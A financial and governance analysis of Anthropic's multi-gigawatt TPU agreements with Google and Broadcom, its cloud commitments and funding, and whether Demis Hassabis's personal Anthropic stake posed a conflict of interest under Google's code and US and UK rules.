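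On April 6, Anthropic (2026) announced a larger agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, called it the company's most significant computing commitment so far. The same day, Broadcom disclosed in its *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to US investors, that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts through Broadcom.

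On April 24, Bloomberg reported that Google Cloud would supply Anthropic with five gigawatts of computing capacity over five years and might add several more later. The same report revealed Google's plan to invest up to $40 billion. According to Quartz, the computing deal "builds on" the agreement with Broadcom.

### Whether the gigawatts add up

Broadcom's 3.5 gigawatts probably overlap with Google Cloud's five, so the total is probably less than 8.5. Broadcom described its 3.5 gigawatts as part of the "multiple gigawatts" Anthropic had committed to. When Anthropic (2026) listed its recent computing deals on May 28, it mentioned only one with these suppliers, "with Google and Broadcom for five gigawatts." It was announcing a $65 billion funding round at the time and had no obvious reason to understate its capacity.

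If the 3.5 gigawatts are part of the five, about 1.5 gigawatts will come directly from Google Cloud. Verdict also describes the new capacity as coming partly through Google Cloud and partly through Broadcom. The split is an inference, because none of the three companies has published one.

The October 2025 capacity is separate from the April capacity, since Anthropic expected the former in 2026 and the latter starts in 2027. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in March that his company was supplying Anthropic with one gigawatt of TPU capacity in 2026, which is probably part of the October plan. The announced total is therefore a little over six gigawatts.

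### What a gigawatt buys and why it takes years

One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If a million TPUs need well over a gigawatt, as the October figures suggest, each accounts for more than a kilowatt, including cooling and networking, so one gigawatt can run somewhat fewer than a million chips and five gigawatts fewer than five million. The new deals could involve even fewer chips, because newer AI chips tend to do more work but use more power each.

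All of these chips need buildings with power. Cape Fear Advisors found a lease for about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus owned by the data center company TeraWulf, which will deliver the capacity in stages during 2027 and 2028. Supplying five gigawatts would take about 12 campuses of that size.

Anthropic mostly rents such sites. It bought only $482 million of property and equipment in the first half of 2026. At the end of June, it had signed about $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet started. These figures come from *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), which also found that some of the power agreements last 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases. Developers borrow against a tenant's promise to pay, so the tenant often has to sign before construction begins.

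Delays are also common. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the AI chip capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned.

### What Google does and what Broadcom does

Google designs the TPU, and Broadcom helps develop each generation and supplies the finished chips. Broadcom has also agreed to supply networking and other parts for Google's AI racks until 2031 at the latest.

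Anthropic also rents TPU capacity directly from Google Cloud, and its minimum commitment to Google comes from a hosting agreement of this kind.

Anthropic also leases equipment from Broadcom. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) puts those leases at $161.2 billion, more than Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google.

Broadcom will take promissory notes instead of cash for up to $42 billion of this rent, about a quarter of the total, and add interest to the debt every quarter. Rijo found in the exhibits to the prospectus that the rate is normally 9 percent a year, but 13 percent for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period. At 9 percent, $1 billion of rent left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion.

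A separate financing company bought chips that Google designed and leases them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, and Cape Fear Advisors found that Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of it. If Anthropic could not pay, Broadcom would bear a large part of the loss.

Google benefits from both routes because each increases Anthropic's use of TPUs. But Anthropic redacted the chip prices in its contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rent it pays Broadcom goes to Google.

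### The minimum commitment to Google

Anthropic's first public prospectus, on October 26, put its minimum spending with Google at about $114.5 billion. An amended version a week later raised this to $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The companies signed the contract in March and were still amending it in October, which may explain the increase.

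The commitment runs from April 2026 to July 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay Google the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. Anthropic can end the agreement early only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

The minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year over the term. Payments will probably start below that and rise, because most of the new capacity arrives in 2027 or later.

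Anthropic expects to spend more than the minimum on TPUs. It has also committed to buy additional TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. The final amount depends on prices and on how much capacity the suppliers deliver. Google is only one of those suppliers, so the whole estimate can't be added to Google's $121.3 billion.

### The earlier figure of $200 billion

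In May 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic had committed to spending about $200 billion on Google Cloud over five years. The deal would start in 2027 and was part of the five-gigawatt agreement, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. A Reuters story in The Standard, *Anthropic commits to spending US$200 billion on Google's cloud and chips*, attributes the figure to one unnamed person with knowledge of the matter.

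The earlier report's figure of $200 billion over five years averages $40 billion a year, more than twice the average annual minimum in the prospectus. Zinner points out that the two figures may not cover the same agreements, so the prospectus does not necessarily correct the earlier report.

The $200 billion figure may be higher than the minimum commitment because it included spending that is likely but not guaranteed. The additional TPU capacity could account for the $78.7 billion difference if Google received between half and two-thirds of the money spent on it. However, the dates do not match exactly, because the minimum commitment began in April 2026 and the reported deal starts in 2027.

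Google's backlog of contracted future cloud revenue gives some support to a figure above the minimum. The backlog roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 to more than $460 billion, an increase of perhaps $230 billion. Anthropic signed its contract in that quarter, but a minimum of $114.5 billion would account for only about half of the increase. The rest could include further spending by Anthropic or come entirely from other customers.

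The better figure for what Anthropic must pay is $121.3 billion, because the prospectus gives the terms and Anthropic is legally responsible for its accuracy. The $200 billion may still turn out to be a good estimate of what Anthropic will spend.

### How far Anthropic depends on Google

Google has the largest minimum commitment of the three big cloud companies, at 44 percent of their $276.2 billion total. The table also includes SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary that rents computing capacity based on Nvidia chips to Anthropic.

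| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Average per year | When Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | If Google fails to remedy a serious breach |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | If Amazon fails to remedy a serious breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7 billion | After a similar breach, or for any part not delivered |
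| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | About $37 billion at full capacity | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

The SpaceXAI bill will probably be the largest of these in the near term. Zinner reports that Anthropic will owe SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That is more than the average monthly minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. But Anthropic can cancel the SpaceXAI agreements fairly easily, while it is committed to Google for years.

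Google's minimum is about 14 percent of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has signed for in computing and infrastructure. Press reports give several lower totals because they count different things. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a range starting at $542 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives a total of up to $750 billion by including chip leases.

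Anthropic depends more on Google's chips than on Google's cloud. If all the equipment leased from Broadcom is TPUs, those leases and the Google minimum together tie nearly a third of Anthropic's commitments to Google's technology. A dispute with Google Cloud might not cut off the Broadcom equipment, but a problem with the TPU's design or supply could affect both sources.

Anthropic's other suppliers give it some protection if Google's service gets worse. In May, Anthropic still described Amazon as its "primary cloud provider and training partner", and its agreement with Amazon also covers up to five gigawatts. Anthropic spent years building software that distributes work among Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and Nvidia and AMD processors, so it could move some work away from Google. It would still owe Google the minimum, though, and would need to find spare capacity elsewhere.

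Anthropic also plans to rely less on the cloud companies through a program called Anthropic Direct. Under it, other companies provide the sites and power and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. The program would reduce Anthropic's dependence on Google's data centers, but not on its chip designs if the new sites were filled with TPUs.

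### Following the money through one cycle

In April 2026 Google paid $10 billion for Anthropic shares. At the average minimum rate, Anthropic would pay Google Cloud that much in a little over seven months. Google would count the payments as revenue over time, as it supplied the capacity.

At that point Google would have its $10 billion back and would also own the shares, but it would have spent money on chips, electricity and buildings to earn the $10 billion. Economically, Google would have swapped computing power for part of Anthropic.

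Google also gains if Anthropic's shares rise. Its April investment bought about 2.6 percent of the company. Investors in the May round valued Anthropic at $900 billion before adding their own money, which made Google's new stake worth about $23 billion. In this example, Alphabet would report $10 billion of cloud revenue and a $13 billion gain on its shares from an initial $10 billion investment. All of the gain would count as pretax profit, but only part of the cloud revenue would.

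At the listing price, Google's whole stake in Anthropic was worth about $147 billion. That is more than the contract the investment helped to support, under which Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion over more than seven years. Google therefore has more money at stake as a shareholder than as a cloud supplier, even before subtracting its costs.

The $40 billion that Google agreed to invest in 2026 would cover about a third of the minimum that Anthropic owes it over the full contract. If Amazon invests the full $25 billion it announced in April and Microsoft invests its maximum of $5 billion, the three companies' total of $70 billion would cover about a quarter of the minimums Anthropic owes them.

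In 2026 alone, however, Google had invested about $20 billion by the end of June, more than the roughly $18.8 billion Anthropic spent on computing from all its suppliers in the first nine months. Anthropic received Google's money well before most of Google's bills.

Part of Google's remaining funding for Anthropic depends on conditions in certain computing agreements with third parties, according to Zinner. Amazon releases up to $15 billion, $5 billion at a time, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon.

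### Is it circular financing?

Money Google invests in Anthropic returns to Google as payment for computing power. Whether this is a problem depends on how Anthropic would pay Google if Google stopped investing. If Anthropic had few paying customers, Google would in effect be buying its own product and reporting the sale as growth.

Anthropic's revenue covered its computing costs in the first nine months of 2026. It had about $33.2 billion of revenue and spent about 57 cents of each dollar on computing. In the first half of 2025, by contrast, it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, so it needed investors' money to pay its suppliers.

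Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, but reported a loss of about $80 billion. The loss came mainly from an accounting charge, because the notes Anthropic owed Amazon became more valuable as its share price rose.

Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) took a less favorable view, saying that Anthropic had "deployed" $126.8 billion of capital without producing any cumulative free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and investment. On Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had used only about $10 billion more cash than it had generated over its lifetime. Most of the capital was still in the bank, although "deployed" implies that it had been spent.

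Some of Anthropic's customer revenue could be circular too, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy Claude for their own use. PitchBook also called Amazon and Google Anthropic's largest "revenue counterparties." Cloud marketplaces accounted for 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, but most of the companies that buy Claude through them are separate businesses, and the cloud company takes a fee for the sale.

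Even excluding every marketplace sale, Anthropic had about $8.5 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026. That would have covered about 95 percent of its computing bill for the same period, which was $8.9 billion according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic has other costs, such as salaries, but the comparison shows that its computing purchases do not depend mainly on money from the cloud companies.

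Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, while about $70 billion of its commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. Kahn notes that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June. If sales stopped growing, it would have to start using investors' money to pay its suppliers.

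Most of that money would not be Google's. Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments before it sold shares in November, and Google has contributed about $33 billion in total.

Investment can increase what Anthropic buys even when customers pay the current bills. According to Downing, less than a third of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to research and development. Anthropic could have chosen to do less of that research. It could also hardly have signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars without large cash reserves. Money from Google and other investors therefore probably helped it place larger orders with Google than its sales alone would have supported.

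## The case that the two holdings are compatible with competing

Defenders of Google's investment usually argue that Google earns money from Claude as well as Gemini, so it can compete hard and still profit if it loses. Technology commentators have made this argument in detail, and Google's executives make a milder version of it. Nobody involved appears to have defended Hassabis's stake in public, so the case for it relies more on inference.

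### Who makes the hedging argument

Google's executives mostly talk about Anthropic as a customer. TheFly, a financial news service, reported that on Alphabet's October 2025 earnings call they were "excited to partner with Anthropic on 1M TPUs." Days after Google announced its April 2026 investment, Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, credited Alphabet's results to its AI investments and "full-stack approach," meaning that Google designs chips, runs data centers, develops models and sells products that use them. According to The Next Web's *Google is investing up to $40 billion in a company*, Google argues that owning all these layers lets it profit from AI whichever model leads.

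Siegler writes in *Big Tech's Big Hedge with Big AI* that stakes in AI laboratories give big technology companies "massive downside protection" in case the laboratories "take over the world." The business newsletter Stratechery wrote that Google's earnings "seemed to confirm the Anthropic hedge." The Next Web goes furthest, arguing that Google would profit from the April deal even if Gemini lost every comparison with Claude for a decade, and that Google could lose only by not investing and letting Amazon have all of Anthropic's business.

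The newsletter scenarica, in *The $73 Billion Hedge*, compares Google's investment to the $150 million that Microsoft put into its struggling rival Apple in 1997. The two companies went on competing for decades. Microsoft's shares had no vote, and neither do Google's, so Google can't vote to make Claude a weaker competitor. The New York Times, quoted by Gruber (2026), judged that Google's 14 percent stake gave it "little control" over Anthropic.

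Investors seemed to like the April deal. Axios reported that Google's shares reached their highest price of the day on the news, though this is weak evidence because technology stocks were rising generally. But Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, expected investors to ask about conflicts of interest because Google and Amazon both fund Anthropic and supply it.

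### What Google loses and recovers on a $100 sale

If a business with $100 to spend on AI chooses Claude instead of Gemini, Google loses the sale but avoids the cost of serving the customer. Xinhua reported that Google Cloud had revenue of $30.71 billion and operating income of $11.12 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of about 36 percent. If Gemini earns the same margin, Google loses about $36 of profit.

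Google recovers some of this by renting computing power to Anthropic. Sacra, a research firm, puts Anthropic's third-quarter computing and infrastructure costs at $9.863 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its revenue at $16.956 billion, so Anthropic spent about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing. Google's share of that spending is not public, but Google accounts for 14 percent of everything Anthropic has signed for and 44 percent of its minimum commitments to the three big cloud companies. The example assumes 25 percent, which gives Google about $15 of rent and, at the same 36 percent margin, $5 of profit.

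Google also collects a fee if the customer buys Claude through Google Cloud. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029*, citing The Information, puts Anthropic's payments to cloud resellers at about a tenth of its projected revenue. Cloud marketplaces bring in about half of Anthropic's revenue, which implies a fee of roughly 20 percent on marketplace sales.

Amazon has received about half of the gross profit on Claude sales through its platform, according to PYMNTS. At the 44 percent gross margin that PitchBook estimated for Anthropic, that would be about $22 of every $100 in sales. The example uses a similar figure for Google, $20, and counts all of it as profit.

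Finally, Google owns a share of Anthropic's profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but Rijo notes that this included $2.0 billion of charges for a donation-matching program. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $8 on each $100 of revenue, and Google's 13 percent share of that would be about $1.

| Effect on Google's profit in one year | Customer buys from Anthropic | Customer buys through Google Cloud |
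|---|---|---|
| Lost profit on Gemini | −$36 | −$36 |
| Profit on computing power rented to Anthropic | +$5 | +$5 |
| Marketplace fee | $0 | +$20 |
| Share of Anthropic's profit | +$1 | +$1 |
| Total | −$30 | −$10 |

On these assumptions, Google does better when the customer picks Gemini, which supports the claim that it still has a reason to compete. The incentive is much weaker on Google's own platform, where Google would earn more by selling Claude if Gemini's margin is below about 25 percent.

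The shares matter more if the customer comes back every year, because investors pay for future sales as well as current ones. Google's stake was worth $147 billion at the listing price, and Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year, so each $100 of annual revenue corresponds to about $217 of Google's stake.

If investors value each dollar of Google's annual profit at $20, the gain on the shares can be compared with the lost Gemini business. Before counting that gain, Google loses $31 a year, worth $620, when a customer buys directly from Anthropic. The $217 gain offsets about a third of that loss. When a customer buys through Google Cloud, Google loses only $11 a year, worth $220, so the gain offsets almost all of the loss.

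### When the hedge pays

The example assumes that the customer would otherwise have bought Gemini. If Anthropic wins the customer from OpenAI, Google loses no sale and still gets the rent, the gain on its shares and perhaps the fee.

At the listing price, Google should come out ahead overall on Claude's direct sales if less than about 44 percent of that money would otherwise have gone to Gemini. On sales through Google Cloud, it should roughly break even if all of the money would otherwise have gone to Gemini.

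Market shares suggest that Google is on the right side of that line. The Next Web gives Claude 32 percent of the market for business access to language models and OpenAI 25 percent. If Claude disappeared and its customers spread across the other developers in proportion to their size, Gemini would need about 30 percent of the whole market, well above OpenAI's share, to pick up 44 percent of them. These shares are probably out of date, since the article names a 2024 model as OpenAI's product. Customers who already use Google Cloud may also be more likely than others to switch to Gemini.

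The hedge is less reliable if Anthropic's share price falls. Before the listing, PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's fair value would drop by 70 to 81 percent if its gross margin fell below 35 percent. A drop of that size from the listing price would reduce the $217 gain to between $41 and $65. Google would then make a net gain on direct sales only if less than 20 to 24 percent of the money would otherwise have gone to Gemini.

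Anthropic owes Google a minimum rent however much it uses, so, unlike in the example, an extra Claude sale brings Google no extra rent until Anthropic's needs exceed that minimum. The minimum also protects Google when Claude sells badly, but, as Zinner points out, a minimum commitment gives the supplier a right to payment without guaranteeing that the customer will have the money.

A general slump in demand for AI would hurt Google, because Gemini's sales, Anthropic's ability to pay and the value of Google's shares could all fall together. Oracle, which also rents computing power to AI companies, is an example of how investors can react to this kind of dependence. Its stock fell 45 percent in the months after it announced a $300 billion contract with OpenAI, according to The Decoder.

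The value of Google's stake also depends on which company beats Gemini. If OpenAI won most of the market, Google's Anthropic shares would probably lose value while Gemini was losing customers, so the claim that Google profits whichever lab wins is too broad. The investment protects Google against losing to Anthropic in particular, and works best while demand for AI is growing.

### Whether Hassabis's interest matches Google's

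The hedging argument can also apply to Hassabis. Google already gains when Anthropic does well, so an executive who owns Anthropic shares benefits from the same outcome as his employer. On this view, his stake adds little to an interest Google had anyway.

This argument is right for some decisions. If Google sells Anthropic more chips at a good price, or Claude takes business from OpenAI, Google and an Anthropic shareholder both benefit. Hassabis also had strong reasons to want Gemini to succeed, because he led the laboratory that makes it and his reputation depended on the results.

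Google's interests and an angel investor's differ when Claude takes a customer from Gemini. In the example, a customer who buys directly from Anthropic every year leaves Google about $400 worse off, even after the gain on its Anthropic shares. The same customer adds about $1,600 to the combined value of Anthropic's outstanding shares. An angel investor gets a small part of that gain and bears none of the loss on Gemini, except through any Alphabet shares he owns.

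Alphabet's managers also negotiated the price, conditions and ownership cap of Google's investment, and they could weigh it against the harm to Gemini. All of Alphabet's shareholders share the gains, even when Gemini loses sales. Hassabis invested privately and keeps any profit, and there is no public evidence that Alphabet had a say in how much he invested.

The same investment can also matter far more to a person than to a company. Google's stake in Anthropic is worth less than a year of Alphabet's operating income, which was running at roughly $160 billion a year in the third quarter. For Hassabis, the only public figure for comparison is DeepMind's sale price, which the Financial Times gives as £400 million. His share of the proceeds is not known, but if he owned a quarter of the company, he received about £100 million, or about $165 million at the exchange rate of the time. A $500,000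 investment in Anthropic's Series A would have been worth about the same amount at the listing price.

Those sums are hypothetical. Hassabis may have invested much less, bought later or sold his shares, in which case the stake could be a minor part of his wealth and the argument that it changes little would be stronger. But that argument depends on his own finances, and Google's much larger holding isn't evidence about them.

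### Early backing as a bet on safety research

On the most sympathetic account, Hassabis invested a modest sum to support researchers who shared his concern about the dangers of AI. Anthropic presented itself from the start as an AI safety company. In 2021 it had no product, so an investor could have seen it more as a research group than as a competitor.

Hassabis's public record fits this account. In May 2023 he and Amodei both signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People at the two laboratories also had earlier ties. In 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote a paper on training AI from human preferences with DeepMind researchers, including the company's co-founder Shane Legg. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's Series A and has long funded work on AI risk, had been an early investor in DeepMind.

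Personal investments across company lines are common in this field. *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια* (Kornaraki, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first backers included, besides Schmidt, Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor who later chaired the UK government's AI safety institute. Semafor described AI industry leaders as a "tight-knit world." Such ties could still be harmful, however common they are.

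None of this is direct evidence of why Hassabis invested. He has not publicly given a reason, and the Financial Times did not suggest one. Amodei's admiration for Hassabis is not evidence of Hassabis's motive. Hassabis's other known angel investments don't clearly suggest a concern for safety either. Inflection AI built a consumer chatbot, and Entrepreneurs First backs many kinds of start-ups. These investments suggest he supports talented people he knows or admires, which could also explain his investment in Anthropic.

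Money is another possible motive. Jones read Hassabis's stake as one of several "strategic moves about his exposure to AI upside." This was a journalist's guess, but people usually buy shares hoping to profit. An investor can care about both safety and returns.

"Small" is also an inference, based on how angel investments are usually small compared with those of professional funds. The account is less convincing if Hassabis invested after 2021, once Anthropic looked more like a competitor.

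Even if the account is correct, it explains only why Hassabis bought the shares, not what they mean to him now. A small early investment could have grown into millions of dollars by the listing. Kornaraki reports that Hogarth, an early backer, missed out on at least $10 million by selling.

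## The case that Hassabis's stake is a conflict of interest

The strongest charge against Hassabis is that from April 2023 until August 2026 he was in charge of Gemini while he may have stood to gain if Claude beat it, and that the public did not know until May 2026. No prominent critic appears to have made this charge. The Financial Times did not allege wrongdoing, and neither did Semafor or Jones when they repeated its story.

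Google's defenders praise its Anthropic shares as a hedge that protects Alphabet's shareholders if Gemini loses customers to Claude. A critic could argue that those shareholders have no reason to want the head of Gemini protected too. Companies pay senior people partly in stock so that they lose money when the company does badly, and owning shares in Gemini's rival works against that. Alphabet requires its directors and executive officers to own a minimum amount of its shares, and its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) describes the rule for outside directors as a way to align their interests with those of shareholders.

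Secrecy makes the problem worse, because people can only allow for a stake when they hear its owner's advice if they know about it. The most likely harm would be an executive arguing a little less forcefully for a project. That would leave no trace, so a critic would struggle to prove that the stake ever changed a decision.

The hypothetical $500,000 Series A investment, which would have been worth $162 million at the listing, gives some idea of how strong the incentive could be. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $68 billion a year. If the share price rises in line with revenue, another $1 billion of yearly sales would add about $2.4 million to the stake. If all of those sales came from Gemini customers who switched to buying directly from Anthropic, Google would be about $4 billion worse off, on the assumptions used earlier for the $100 sale. Hassabis would need to own about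 0.06 percent of Alphabet, a holding worth more than $1 billion, to lose as much on Alphabet shares as he gained on Anthropic.

But few decisions in a research laboratory could move $1 billion of yearly sales to a competitor. An executive who tried it would also risk his career and reputation for a modest gain.

### The decisions the stake could affect

Hassabis helped set Google DeepMind's research priorities as part of his job. His stake in Anthropic gave him a reason to steer Gemini away from Anthropic's best markets, or to publish findings that Google might have kept for itself. Google's own stake gives it only a weak reason to do the same, since it still loses money when a Gemini customer buys Claude directly from Anthropic.

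There is no public evidence that Hassabis held Gemini back. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the August restructuring followed model delays and high-profile departures. But delays have many causes, and these hurt the laboratory he had spent 16 years building. He may also have left many of the decisions about Gemini to others. In his August memo, he wrote that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while."

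Hiring raises a similar problem because Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete for the same researchers, and a lab head who owns Anthropic shares has less reason to stop them from leaving for Anthropic. Google's own Anthropic shares also offset some of its loss when a researcher leaves, but Google still has to find a replacement. Hassabis presumably had a say in the pay and promotion of senior staff, but no public account describes him making it easier for anyone to join Anthropic.

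Hassabis's investment in Ineffable Intelligence is arguably a clearer example of a conflict of interest. He gains if its founder, Silver, recruits well, and Google DeepMind is an obvious place to recruit from. Google's public praise for companies started by former employees suggests that it does not much mind.

The division of TPUs between Gemini and Anthropic is harder to judge. When chips are scarce, Gemini can't use the ones that Google Cloud rents to Anthropic. Hassabis's stake would make him more willing to give them up, and Google, as Anthropic's shareholder and supplier, also has reasons to rent them out. But as head of Gemini, Hassabis is supposed to argue for the laboratory's needs so that Pichai can weigh them against Google Cloud's. If he argued less forcefully because of his shares, Pichai could make a worse decision even without a stake of his own. What Hassabis asked for and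 who made the final decision are not publicly known.

Google's investments in Anthropic come closest to a textbook conflict, because a buyer wants a low price and existing shareholders want a high one. Google's $10 billion bought about 2.6 percent of Anthropic in April 2026 but would have bought only about 1 percent at May's price. At the May price, existing shareholders' holdings would have ended up about 1.6 percent larger, which is about $2.6 million on a stake worth $162 million. The April purchase was therefore a poor way to help Anthropic's early investors, if anyone at Google intended that.

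Google's first investments matter more than its later ones because Anthropic was then a small company that needed cash to train its models. If Hassabis already owned shares and advised Google to invest, he had an actual conflict of interest. No public account shows that he took part in the investment talks or explains who at Google approved the deals.

Confidential information could pass between Google DeepMind and Anthropic in either direction. Hassabis knew what Google DeepMind planned to release, and telling Anthropic could have raised the value of his shares while harming Google. Google's own stake in Anthropic would have offset only part of that harm. Early investors also sometimes hear about a company's unreleased products from its founders. If Hassabis had used such information at work, he would have helped Gemini and hurt his own investment. Google's code of conduct forbids both,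 and employees who obtain a competitor's secrets must contact Google's lawyers immediately. There is no evidence that Hassabis did either.

Anthropic's listing added a legal risk. Some people at Google know more about Anthropic's chip orders than other investors do, and anyone who trades Anthropic shares on important information of that kind could break US insider-trading law.

Advising governments has become a larger part of Hassabis's work. In May 2023 he, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to discuss the risks of AI. Pichai wrote in August 2026 that Hassabis had been spending much of his time "engaging externally." His new role would let him focus on shaping the future of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

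Officials know that Hassabis works for Google and can take that into account. If Google and Anthropic want the same policy, his private stake adds little to the conflict. It matters more when the companies disagree, for example about how strictly to regulate the most capable models, or when officials treat him as a scientist with no commercial interest. Nothing public suggests that he has favored Anthropic's position over Google's.

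### Google's code of conduct

Google tells employees to avoid investing in a competitor or business partner if the investment might cause them, or appear to cause them, to act in a way that could harm Google. Anthropic is both a competitor and a business partner. Google does not ban all such investments, but employees have to consider, among other things, how much the company competes with Google and whether they can influence any business between the two.

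| What employees must consider | How it applies to Hassabis |
|---|---|
| Overlap between their role and the company's business | Limited in 2021, almost complete from April 2023, smaller since August 2026 |
| Size of the investment, including compared with their net worth | Unknown |
| Whether the company is private or public | Private until November 2026 |
| Percentage of the company they own | Unknown, but probably below 1 percent |
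| Ability to manage and control the company | None reported |

Hassabis's lack of control over Anthropic and his probably small percentage count in his favor, but the overlap between his job and Anthropic's business weighs heavily against him, because almost any improvement to Gemini could draw customers away from Anthropic. If he still owned the shares in April 2023, he had at least the appearance of a conflict from then on, which Google also tells employees to avoid. Employees already in that position are supposed to review it with their manager, in his case Pichai, and with Google's ethics office.

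Even if Google had permitted Hassabis's stake in 2021, it could still have become a conflict of interest later. Google warns employees in its code of conduct that a situation can become a conflict as circumstances change. By the end of April 2023, Google had invested in Anthropic and Hassabis had taken charge of Google's competing models. Google may have worded its code differently at the time, but either change was a good reason to bring up the stake again.

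The code also gives Google first claim on business opportunities that employees discover through their work. If Hassabis heard about Anthropic's fundraising through his, he should have offered the opportunity to Google before investing himself. He could equally have heard about it from a friend. Tallinn, who led the Series A, had sat on DeepMind's board with him from December 2011 until January 2014.

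If Google approved the stake, it should have a record, because its ethics office reports approvals for vice presidents and more senior staff to an internal compliance committee. Outsiders would probably never see that record.

Since August 2026, Hassabis has also held a post at Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose *Code of Conduct* has the same general rule against conflicts of interest and the appearance of them. Both codes mainly address harm to the company and its users, so they give little protection to a government official who receives one-sided advice.

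### US disclosure rules

A listed US company must disclose any transaction above $120,000 in which a related person has a material interest. eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons* covers directors, executive officers, large voting shareholders and their close relatives. Google's deals with Anthropic far exceed that threshold. Hassabis was not an Alphabet director, so the rule could apply to him only if he was an executive officer.

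Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a company's executive officers include its president, any vice president in charge of a principal business unit or function, and anyone else who makes policy for the company. Executives of a subsidiary can count if they make policy for the parent.

Alphabet did not count Hassabis as an executive officer. It said its executive officers on April 6, 2026, were Pichai, Anat Ashkenazi, Ruth Porat, Philipp Schindler and Kent Walker. Alphabet seems to apply the definition narrowly to everyone. A critic could object that the laboratory behind Gemini is surely a principal unit of a company that describes its strategy as "AI-first," but the list also leaves out the head of Google Cloud, a division that takes in more than $30 billion a quarter.

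Hassabis has been chief scientist of Alphabet since August, a title that sounds closer to the definition of an executive officer. But he is probably still not one, because he gave up daily management when he received the title. Alphabet's board appoints the executive officers, and neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned such an appointment in their memos.

Even if he were, Alphabet would almost certainly not have to disclose the stake. The rule exempts a person whose only interest in a deal is owning less than 10 percent of the other company. Ten percent of Anthropic after the Series A would have cost about $62 million, half the money raised in that round. Alphabet's policy on such transactions has a stricter limit of 5 percent, or about $31 million, which is still a very large sum for an angel investor.

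Executive officer status would matter more under Alphabet's code of conduct, because Alphabet promises to publish waivers of the code on its website for directors and executive officers, but not for other employees.

### UK directors' duties

British law is stricter, but its main conflict-of-interest rules apply to company directors. Under the Companies Act 2006, a director must avoid situations in which a personal interest conflicts, or could conflict, with the company's interests, unless the other directors give permission. A director must also tell the other directors about any interest in a deal the company is considering. The Act has no exemption for stakes below 5 or 10 percent, but it does not cover interests too minor to create a real conflict.

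Hassabis does not appear to have been a director during the years in question. The *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* from Companies House, the official UK register, lists him as a director of DeepMind's main British company from December 2010 to January 24, 2014. He left the board on the day several new directors joined after the sale to Google, and he had not returned by November 2025.

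Hassabis was also not on the board of DeepMind Holdings in early 2025, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND HOLDINGS LIMITED (12181850)*. He was not a director of Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he leads, in 2024. Companies House's *Company Overview for ISOMORPHIC LABS LIMITED (13223825)* shows that its two directors that year were Valentine Bohan and Kenneth Yi, who were also the directors of DeepMind's main British company.

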